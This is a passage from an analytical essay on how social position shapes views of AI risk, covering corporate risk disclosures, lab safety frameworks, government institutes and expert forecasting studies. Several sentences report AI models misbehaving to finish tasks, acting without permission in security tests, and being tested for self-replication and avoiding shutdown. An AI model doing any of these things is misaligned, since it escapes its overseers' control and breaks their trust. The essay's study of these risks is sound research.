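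The motive is clearer here than in the other accusations, but a motive is not evidence of insincerity. Better evidence would be internal documents in which executives dismiss the dangers they describe in public, or a pattern of supporting only rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Neither Sacks's phrase nor the list in *Views on AI aren't binary* provides such evidence. Bristow and colleagues make the more careful claim that academics and campaigners who honestly believe in the danger may help the companies without meaning to. That could be true even if nobody is lying and the danger is real.

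The related complaint that AI safety takes attention and money from AI ethics can be partly tested. In experiments on the public, Hoes and Gilardi did not find that safety distracted people from ethics. But grants and lawmakers' time are more limited than public concern, and neither side has shown what the funders of AI safety would otherwise have paid for.

### The argument turned around

People in AI safety can make much the same argument about their critics. An ethics researcher has spent years learning to document bias and has built a reputation on it. If rogue agents were the greater danger, this expertise would matter less, and funding and prestige would go to rivals. An egalitarian may also prefer to focus on a danger caused by a rich company rather than one that could arise from an honest engineering mistake. Some writers sympathetic to AI safety have described the complaint about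 distraction as a disguised fight over status.

Bristow and colleagues list the evidence that safety researchers offer, and say that critics often respond with labels such as "fearmongering" instead of arguments and dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect". That description has become hard to defend as the models have improved. Yet a bad argument can have many causes, and nobody has shown that the critics' careers are among them. Some ethics researchers also suffered professionally for raising their concerns, often at companies that now advertise their commitment to safety. That experience gives them a reason, apart from protecting their own status, to distrust those companies.

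### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues think it is a mistake to divide people into two camps. They describe the stereotype of each camp and argue that many people fit neither. They name other groups with their own views: accelerationists who want AI developed as fast as possible, security professionals, open-source programmers, investors, and people in poorer countries whom the debate mostly ignores. Researchers also disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether companies should release their models for anyone to download, and whether international competition allows anyone to slow down. A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't reliably predict their answers to the others.

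Despite their disputes, the two communities both want regulation, distrust companies' promises and worry that early design mistakes will be hard to undo. Bristow and colleagues trace many of the disputes to a disagreement about how likely an AI system is to escape human control. They also notice an odd difference in how the communities assign blame. Ethics researchers regard the problems as social, and so harder to solve, yet believe developers could do something about them. Safety researchers think developers have the ability to solve the problems, which they regard as technical, but doubt that developers can act freely while their rivals keep going. That doubt is a structural argument, even though the safety community is best known for fearing rogue agents.

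Bristow and colleagues base their case on examples and on diagrams that other people had posted online, and they know of no thorough map of opinion. A survey that put the same questions to both communities could show whether the answers fall into two clusters. The hostility would be real even if the answers did not cluster. Bristow and colleagues considered the subject so sensitive that they withheld some of their references and did not name anyone who had commented on their drafts. They fear that the stereotypes will become true if people keep using them, as researchers learn which opinions their side expects and stop voicing the rest.

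## The AI risks that companies and governments name officially

Surveys record what individuals fear, but Douglas wrote mainly about groups and institutions. An institution's official documents are closer to her subject, because many people have to agree on them and they show outsiders whom the institution holds responsible. They are a poor guide to what anybody inside believes, because lawyers edit them, competitors read them, and opponents can quote them in court.

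Her theory suggests that institutions will blame dangers on outsiders and overlook those that come from how they themselves work. A company that sells AI would therefore write about criminals who abuse its products, and leave out the race to sell them and the power that the winners gain. A government would write about criminals and foreign enemies but not its own police.

### Two hundred companies and 24 risks

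*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined which AI risks large companies acknowledge. It covered the world's 100 largest listed companies in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, as well as ethics principles, AI policies and reports on social and environmental issues. A search for 165 terms produced 7,085 passages. A language model compared these with a list of 24 AI risks, and a person made the final decision on whether each company acknowledged each risk. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognized that the risk existed or mattered, even if it did nothing about it.

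Thirty-two of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62 percent acknowledged none, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 54 to 70. Companies in the top 100 acknowledged an average of 2.9 of the 24 risks, and five risks accounted for more than half of those acknowledgments.

The table shows these five and some others. An asterisk marks the five risks that a separate panel of 272 experts expected to do the most severe harm by 2030. The last column is an added interpretation, since Saeri and colleagues did not sort the risks into these families.

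| Risk | Share of the top 100 that acknowledged it | Closest family of threat |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | Structural, or a simple fault |
| Weapons and cyberattacks* | 35% | Misuse |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | Misuse |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | Structural, or a simple fault |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | Structural |
| False information* | 16% | Simple fault |
| Environmental harm | 16% | Structural |
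| Dangerous capabilities* | 4% | Rogue agent or misuse |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | Structural |
| Misalignment | 2% | Rogue agent |
| Competitive dynamics* | 0% | Structural |
| Power centralization* | 0% | Structural |

In the sample of 200, one company acknowledged "competitive dynamics", the risk that developers or states race each other and neglect safety. None acknowledged "power centralization", the risk that AI concentrates power and resources among those who own or control it.

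Across the risks, the correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. This makes it unlikely that companies give the gravest risks much priority, but it does not show that companies avoid them.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some of the research group's other funders are among the 200 companies. Saeri and colleagues report that no funder influenced the results, which are unflattering to large companies.

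### Victims and culprits

The expert panel had also rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, meaning how exposed it was and how much the risk would hurt it. A top-100 company was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each extra point on the panel's five-point scale. For example, 67 percent of the companies most vulnerable to the devaluation of human creativity acknowledged that risk, compared with 17 percent of moderately vulnerable companies.

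Part of this link may exist only because some sectors write more about AI. The published percentages imply that the companies most vulnerable to devaluation were the 18 in the information sector, which covers software, media and telecommunications. Those 18 acknowledged an average of 7.1 risks each, while the other 82 averaged about 2. Information companies acknowledged about 3.6 times as many risks overall and were about 4.2 times as likely to acknowledge devaluation, so vulnerability to devaluation adds little to the general difference. As with people who rate every hazard highly, a better test would identify which risks stand out within each company's own list.

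When rating responsibility, the panel considered who causes a harm and who can prevent it. Saeri and colleagues found no apparent relationship between these ratings and what companies acknowledged. Together, the two results suggest that companies are somewhat more willing to write about dangers that could hurt them than about dangers they could cause, as Douglas would expect. But the responsibility test is weak because companies that deploy AI scored between about 3.7 and 4.7 on the panel's five-point scale for every risk, which leaves little variation to compare with their statements.

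The most quoted figures concern the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of them (85 percent) acknowledged discrimination as a risk, and two (15 percent) acknowledged misalignment. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 13 companies. The 15 percent figure is much less certain, because two out of 13 is compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 42 percent.

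It may also be too low, because Saeri and colleagues left out model cards, the reports in which developers describe their tests of a particular model. Model cards are a natural place to discuss misalignment. The two developers were the only companies in the top 100 that acknowledged misalignment. If companies simply hid the dangers they create, AI developers would be the least likely to mention this one.

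### Self-protection, law and habit

Self-protection does explain some of the pattern, since a software company can warn about criminals using AI without accusing itself. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of US-listed companies' annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that many technology companies attributed the social risks of AI to third parties who misuse it and rarely acknowledged their own part in developing the technology.

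But discrimination, the risk that companies acknowledged most, does not fit this explanation, because a bank whose software unfairly rejects loan applicants cannot easily blame an outsider. Legal liability better explains why companies acknowledge it. Many countries already forbid discrimination in hiring and lending, regulate personal data, and let writers and artists sue over copying. Companies have compliance departments for these laws, and an AI policy gives them something to show a judge. No comparable law makes a company liable for contributing to an AI race.

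Liability and self-protection both predict that companies that could gain power from AI won't name power centralization as a risk. A company that wrote that AI might give it too much power would give competition authorities evidence against it. The two explanations make different predictions about the many companies in the top 100 that mainly buy AI from others. A retailer or a food company loses if a few AI developers gain power over the whole economy, so self-protection gives it a reason to complain, but none did. Some may have complained about depending on a single supplier, but that is a business risk, and Saeri and colleagues were looking for harm to society.

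This suggests that the kind of document strongly affects which risks it names. Companies use annual reports to tell shareholders what could reduce the value of their shares. In the study of US annual reports, legal and competitive risks dominated, and 43 percent of companies described AI as a risk, while only 23 percent described it as part of their main business. The fear of falling behind rivals, the one cultural theory predicts for individualists, is common in these reports. It does not count as "competitive dynamics", which covers only races that make AI less safe.

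Existing disclosure rules probably explain some of the rest. About 40 percent of companies that provide computing infrastructure acknowledged environmental harm, compared with 16 percent of the top 100. If companies were simply protecting themselves, infrastructure providers would acknowledge this harm less often, because their chips and data centers use the electricity. But many large companies have reported their emissions for years, because regulators require it or investors expect it, and they can easily add AI to those reports. US rules also require public companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity, which may be why so many acknowledge cyberattacks.

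Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report on a short common list of AI risks, plus others chosen for their sector and their role in AI. Such a rule would also test why companies leave some risks out. If they began to discuss power centralization once asked about it, their earlier silence would have been due more to habit than to concealment. They might instead answer with stock phrases, which the study of annual reports found were already common.

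### What the AI laboratories put in their safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek were not publicly traded when Saeri and colleagues drew their sample, so the results leave out several of the most important developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks, policies that set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous.

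Official frameworks focus mainly on misuse and rogue AI agents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and misalignment. Neither company set a threshold for unemployment or for its own economic power.

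Anthropic's emphasis has shifted from misuse by people toward misbehavior by its own models. In October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's scaling policy, which matches safeguards to a model's abilities, had so far come into force mainly because of misuse by people. The first danger in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, is sabotage by the company's own models. In August, Webull reported, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because it had seen models misbehave to complete difficult tasks. It still thought a catastrophe unlikely.

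If companies were simply protecting themselves, we would not expect one to publish a worse risk rating for its own product. But the rating was still low, and Anthropic markets itself as the careful laboratory, so this candor can also help its reputation. Both ethics researchers and investors have alleged that safety warnings serve established companies.

A company can leave a risk out of its framework without denying the danger. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought it odd that Anthropic's August report left cyberattacks out of its core threats. Yet Anthropic included cyberattacks in the rules it has proposed for all developers of the most capable models, alongside biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. It chose these four because it considered the harm severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. A lasting concentration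 of power would also be severe and hard to reverse, so whether to include it depends on how soon one expects it, or on whether one thinks model tests could detect it.

Google DeepMind explained more openly why it focused on some risks over others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah and colleagues at the company published in April 2025, divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. It sets structural risks aside because each seems to need its own solution, and because the solutions often involve new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone.

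Allan Dafoe, who introduced the structural perspective with Zwetsloot in 2019, co-wrote the paper after moving from a university to Google DeepMind. The company's technical plan keeps structural risks as a category but leaves them to others. Dafoe is one of about thirty co-authors, so his case cannot show how an employer affects people's beliefs, and a paper on technical methods can reasonably leave out politics. But that only partly justifies the omission, because although a company cannot end a race by itself, it can decide how fast to release its own models and what to lobby for.

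### The fears in a share prospectus

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file a document warning investors of all the important risks. Anthropic's filing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, has an unusually long risk section. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives its length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports 93 pages of risks for Anthropic and 38 for its rival SpaceX.

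Anthropic named all three families of threat in its S-1 risk factors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warnings that people could use its models for malware and attacks on infrastructure, and that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic also told investors that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries", the danger that none of the 200 companies in Saeri and colleagues' study had acknowledged.

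The company also came close to describing competitive dynamics. According to Mills, it acknowledged that its success depends heavily on having the best models, and that the models' abilities may advance faster than it can develop safety measures.

Anthropic assigns blame differently for different risks. When it writes about misaligned behavior, it means its own models, which write much of its code and do a growing share of its research. It attributes concentrated power to AI "deployed at scale" and names no company. It treats the control that a few people have over Anthropic itself as a matter for shareholders. On the cover, the company explains that its co-founders will jointly control 50.1 percent of the general vote, and it directs readers to a section on the risks of its governance.

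Securities law helps explain the length and tone of the risk list. Investors who lose money can sue over an important risk that a company failed to mention, but they have a weaker case if it warned them, so a long list helps protect the company. Before the filing appeared, The State of AI, a website, predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputation and liability, and the filing largely did. Ortutay quotes the company's warning that a serious accident with anyone's AI could bring a public backlash and new rules that "could adversely affect our business".

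Such translation leaves out some harms. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, found one passing mention of overreliance on AI and none of deskilling, the loss of skills people no longer practice. If Claude made its users worse at their jobs, the harm would fall on them and their employers, and Anthropic might even sell more. Chakravorti, who keeps a register of AI harms with the charity Oxfam, wants the company to publish a second document about risks to the public. Some other omissions Chakravorti lists, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that flagged innocent people, are poor evidence of evasion because they involved other organizations' systems.

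Chakravorti also noticed Anthropic's warning to investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A company that could be sued both for what it discloses and for what it omits will word its filings to reduce legal risk, so this filing is weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe.

People at the company have spoken much more bluntly. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that in the weeks before the filing, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the laboratories were gambling with people's lives, and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow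 automated AI development.

Anthropic told investors that its technology "could" threaten humanity, which could mean a chance of one in a million or one in four. This vagueness may be why readers disagreed about the filing. Mills called its warnings the wildest in the history of such documents, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic mentioned extinction only briefly and played down the danger. Mills was comparing the filing with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with the threat as people in AI safety see it.

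Anthropic's three kinds of document are useful to compare because the company has the same owners, staff and commercial interests whether it writes for investors, regulators or safety researchers. It told investors about the risk of concentrated power but left it out of the four risks that it wants governments to regulate. Social position alone cannot explain that difference. The purpose of each document explains part of it, and the company's interests may too, since a warning to investors restricts the company less than a law that limits its power.

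### Safety institutes that changed their names

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would work more closely with the national security community, and a new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI.

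People disagreed about how much this changed. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". The OECD's entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the new mandate as broader because it covers both safety and security. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wanted the institute to promote AI instead, thought the change achieved little, since the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

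The institute's later work mostly supports the think tank's description. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI models can copy themselves to other computers without help. In July it announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. It was still studying loss of control in 2026. So the new name changed very little about its work on rogue agents, since a model that escapes from its operators is easily described as a security problem.

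The institute no longer covered bias, but it still studied some social questions, including misinformation from AI. In 2025 its researchers helped run experiments with about 77,000 British adults on how well chatbots change people's political opinions. They found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The official change was therefore narrower than the headlines suggested, but it fits the theory. Governments are often accused of bias and of restricting speech, since police forces and benefit offices use AI to make decisions about citizens, and ministers decide what people may post online. Threats from criminals and hostile states come from outside the government. A more ordinary explanation is that Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection, so a new institute with scarce technical staff had good reason to leave those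 subjects to them. Diplomacy may also have influenced the wording, because Kyle made the announcement days after a summit in Paris at which the American vice-president had attacked excessive regulation of AI.

The American change went further. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would "ensure US dominance" of AI standards, Robertson reports in *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*. The new center was to look for security flaws and hidden influence in foreign AI systems and to oppose foreign rules that burden American companies. The old institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February, soon after the change of president.

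The center's publications reflect the new priorities. In September 2025 it evaluated models from DeepSeek and judged them less capable and less secure than American ones, and more likely to repeat the Chinese government's account of events. Those findings may well be correct, but choosing to evaluate a rival's models is a decision about which dangers matter. The center also kept some of its old work. It continued to work with OpenAI and Anthropic to test American models, and weapons and cyberattacks remained on its list of risks.

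The British and American institutes were founded within days of each other and had similar staff and methods. After 2025, rogue agents were still a prominent part of the British institute's research, while the American one spoke mainly of rivals and standards. Cultural theory does not predict this split, because it would class both institutes as hierarchies: they are government bodies full of technical experts. A change of government in Washington is a simpler explanation. The American wording does, however, match what the theory predicts for individualists, whose main fear is losing the race.

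### The European and Chinese lists

The European Union and China have both published official lists of AI risks. The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way for developers to show that they obey the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks to health, safety, rights and society, and should consider examples such as discrimination and the concentration of power.

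A Chinese standards committee published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and an expanded one a year later. The first version already covers a wider range of dangers than the four mandatory European ones, including biased algorithms, leaked data, weapons, unemployment and people's dependence on what algorithms show them. It also describes AI that copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. The idea of a rogue agent therefore also appears outside one Californian community, although the committee may have taken it from the international debate.

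| Document | Misuse | Rogue agent | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposed rules | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | Loss of control, automated AI research | Not among the four risks |
| Anthropic's share filing | Cyberattacks, weapons, state surveillance | Harmful actions by autonomous models | Concentrated wealth and power |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 paper | Covered | Covered | Named, then set aside |
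| EU code of practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Loss of control | Concentrated power, as an example of further risks |
| Chinese framework (2024) | Weapons, crime, propaganda | AI that seizes control | Unemployment, inequality, foreign export restrictions |

The Chinese drafters' list of structural threats is the clearest example of an institution choosing whom to blame for a danger it names. They listed the risk that certain countries would use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips and software, as the United States was then doing to China. They also warned that AI could be used to interfere in other countries' affairs and weaken their social order. They did not present a government's surveillance or censorship of its own citizens as a danger, whereas Anthropic, an American company, warned investors about authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance.

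All five documents cover both misuse and rogue agents, although they come from companies and governments, including democracies and a one-party state. This much agreement would be surprising if institutions chose which dangers to name mainly to suit themselves. The lists are not independent, because experts in different countries read the same research and some advise both companies and governments. But they would also be likely to agree if the dangers were real.

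### Do institutions omit the threats they create?

The simple version of the hypothesis, that companies hide the dangers they create, is wrong. AI developers were the only companies in the top 100 to acknowledge misalignment, computing companies acknowledged environmental harm more than other companies did, and Anthropic described its own models' misbehavior at length. Fortune also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated cases in which their models had acted without permission during security tests, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to hide the danger.

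The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that institutions tend to leave out threats whose obvious remedy would make the institutions smaller or weaker. The remedy for misalignment is more safety researchers, whom laboratories employ, and the remedy for criminal misuse is more security officials. Hardly any of these institutions prioritized concentrated power, whose remedy is breaking up companies or limiting governments. This is close to Douglas's view that people prefer explanations that leave their own organization intact.

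The same pattern would appear if institutions just wrote about the problems they know how to fix. A laboratory can test a model for deception, but it has no test for whether society is becoming too unequal. Separating the two explanations would require a threat that an institution could easily reduce, but only by giving up some of its own power. A laboratory's market share is one candidate. The company can measure it and could cap it or share its technology, but does not treat it as a danger in its safety framework.

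Governments can sometimes name their own use of AI as a danger and accept limits on it. The European Union's AI Act bans official schemes that score citizens on their behavior and restricts live face recognition by the police. But it does not apply to AI that governments use only for military, defense or national security purposes.

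## Two attempts to bring experts together: adversarial collaboration and a Delphi panel

If social position shapes people's fears partly by determining whom they listen to, then getting opponents to listen to one another should bring their views closer. Two research teams have organized such exchanges about AI, though neither set out to study social position. In one, two small groups who disagreed sharply about catastrophe argued with each other for eight weeks. In the other, members of a large panel gave anonymous ratings and could revise them after seeing everyone else's.

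### Specialists and superforecasters

The argument over catastrophe followed a tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, forecasting long-term dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were specialists in these dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects.

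The organizers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, so participants had a reason to engage with people who disagreed with them. Their final forecasts still differed widely. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers by mid-2025, and the two groups were about equally accurate on these. Both underestimated AI progress. For example, the specialists had given AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent, but AI systems reached it in July 2025. The specialists were less wrong about AI, as one would expect if people know their own field best. This only weakly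 supports their fear of extinction, since someone can foresee what AI will be able to do and still misjudge how dangerous it will be.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants in two camps, a concerned camp made up entirely of specialists and a skeptical camp made up mainly of superforecasters. They explained and discussed their reasons, and searched for questions that might settle the dispute.

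At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25 percent, and the median skeptic put it at 0.1 percent. At the end, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent, so the median concerned participant still thought catastrophe about 170 times as likely as the median skeptic did. In groups this small, a few changed answers can move the medians that much. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues concluded in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither camp had moved substantially toward the other.

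Much of the work went into finding cruxes, which here meant questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's data files, a person called Eve sees a 15 percent chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Eve puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 3 percent and would still say 3 percent after such an attack, so the question is not a crux for Eve.

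Good cruxes are rare for a mathematical reason. A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they would make after learning each possible answer to a question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. So nobody can expect, on average, to change their mind in a particular direction. The two camps can expect the outcome of an event to narrow the gap between them, on average, only if they also disagree about how likely the event is.

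Suppose the concerned camp sees a 60 percent chance of an alarming test result by 2030. If it happens, they will raise their estimated chance of catastrophe from 20 to 25 percent, and if it does not, they will lower it to 12.5 percent (0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 20). The skeptics see only a 10 percent chance of the result, so they expect the concerned camp's estimate to fall to 13.75 percent on average (0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 12.5), which would narrow the 20-point gap between the camps by about 6 points.

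The real cruxes were much weaker. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of their top questions to narrow the 20-point gap by about 1 percentage point. Most of the disagreement was about matters that no single event before 2030 seemed likely to settle.

The camps were much closer on the broader question of how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The skeptics' median estimate was 30 percent, and the concerned camp's was 40 percent. Many skeptics apparently had stronger doubts about the danger coming soon than about its existence.

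### What the argument did not change

The two camps also disagreed about what counts as a good reason. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics thought were a poor guide to the future. This difference may come from their work. Superforecasters earn their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years, where the frequency of similar past events is often a good guide. AI safety specialists study systems that do not exist yet, so they have to rely more on theory. If each camp trusts the method that brings success in its own work, more argument will do little to change minds, because each will judge the other's arguments by its own standard.

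The two sides also had different things to lose by changing their minds. A safety researcher who decided the danger was negligible would have to ask whether the job was still worth doing. A superforecaster could raise an estimate from 0.1 to 3 percent without changing careers, though someone known for sober predictions may not want to look gullible. These motives could explain why neither side moved, but so could an honest difference in judgment, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

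The adversarial collaboration also cannot show how strongly position and belief are linked among experts in general, because the organizers chose people who disagreed, and the two sides were split almost entirely by occupation. A better test would include many skeptical AI specialists and many worried superforecasters. If participants reasoned like others in their occupation, even those they disagreed with, the difference in method would come from occupation. Occupation would matter less if they reasoned like the people who shared their opinion.

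Such a stalemate is fairly normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of scholars looking back on their own collaborations said that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent gave an answer that amounted to "it's complicated". Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but they often came away with a better idea of when each side's theory holds. Rosenberg's team published its results in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 with the subtitle "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration".

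### Three rounds without names

In a Delphi study, panelists answer a questionnaire alone, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons with the names removed, and may then revise their own answers. The method avoids direct confrontation and aims to reduce conformity and deference to status. Panelists can't give a famous professor's comment extra weight if they don't know who wrote it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in September, October and November 2025. For each risk, panelists spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new precautions against AI risks, and once assuming they would add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.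 Before the later rounds, panelists saw charts of everyone's ratings, anonymous comments and a summary of those comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

Four of the five risks with the highest expected severity fall within the three families of threat, with at least one in each. The fifth, false information, is closer to a simple fault, because the panel's definition covered only falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently. The last column is an interpretation added here.

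| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With pragmatic precautions | Closest family of threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | Rogue agent or misuse |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Structural |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | Misuse |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | Structural |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% | Simple fault |

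The severity scores are within 0.05 points of one another, so their order means little. Misalignment, the clearest rogue-agent threat among the 24 risks, was not in the top five for severity. But its chance of causing a catastrophe without new precautions was about 17 percent, slightly higher than for competitive dynamics.

These percentages are high partly because the definition of catastrophe was broad, covering more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harms such as a global collapse of democracy. Two panelists who both wrote 20 percent could have had very different events in mind. Estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent in forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as roughly 800 million deaths.

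The panel's disagreement is easier to see in the answers to a simpler question, which asked each expert to choose three of the 24 risks as their top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of the experts, followed by power centralization (23.5 percent), disinformation and influence (22.1 percent), and then dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality (21.6 percent each). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent on average. Experts chose the top concern only about twice as often as that, and nearly three quarters of them left it out.

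The paper and its supplement report the final ratings but not how much they changed between rounds, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the feedback brought panelists closer to agreement. The questionnaire also came with each panelist's earlier answers filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

### How the panel was put together

Social position could have affected the results through the way panelists were selected. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Ninety-nine percent met the experience requirement. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. About 40 percent of the panel came instead through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. As in Field's survey, people who had chosen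 to work on AI risk were unlikely to think it trivial, and skeptics had little reason to volunteer.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists risk managers from banks, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors and government policymakers among the participants. But 45 percent of those who named their employer worked at universities and 24 percent at other research organizations, compared with 5 percent in government and 4 percent at leading AI companies. Seventy-nine percent of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe, and 68 percent of the panel were men.

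Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. The team wanted informed answers, but this meant that the people judging a risk had often chosen to work on it. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for opaque AI systems. If specialists in every field rate their own risk one point higher than outsiders would, every risk will look worse than it would to the whole panel, although the ranking may stay the same. If only some fields attract unusually worried people, the ranking will change as well.

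The results are some evidence against the idea that experts simply promote their own subject. On average they claimed knowledge of about eight of the 24 risks, so "own field" was a loose category. Sixty percent claimed expertise in opaque systems and 57 percent in governance failure, but neither was among the five most common concerns. Only 31 percent claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, the most common concern. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when everyone chose their concerns but only twentieth in severity when people who knew the subject rated it, so knowing about a risk may sometimes make people less worried about it.

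The panelists' views on responsibility are closer to what interested Douglas. For nearly all the risks, they gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Few panelists worked for either group, so they were mostly holding other people responsible. That fits the theory, but the panelists may also be right, since developers and governments are well placed to prevent the harm. One dissenter wanted to hold users more responsible, arguing that if knife makers had to answer for knife crime, they would end up making blunt knives.

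### The missing comparison

The published study does not compare the ratings by employer, gender or region, so it cannot show whether position predicts which AI risks an expert fears. The concerns question is the best one for testing this, because everybody chose from the same 24 risks. Researchers could test whether employer, discipline, gender or region predicts a person's three choices, and whether any differences remain after accounting for the person's claimed fields of expertise. They could also compare severity ratings from the first and last rounds to see whether the gaps between groups shrank after feedback. The team has put its data online, so others could run these analyses if the files link the answers to these characteristics.

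Even then, only large differences would be detectable. If about a quarter of the panel named some concern, the gap between the 102 university experts and the 30 at companies other than the leading AI developers would have to be about 18 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The gap between men and women would have to be about 12 points. Only nine panelists worked at leading AI companies, so comparisons with them would require a gap of about 30 points. A study designed to answer the question would recruit equal numbers from each kind of employer.

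### Breaking arguments into premises

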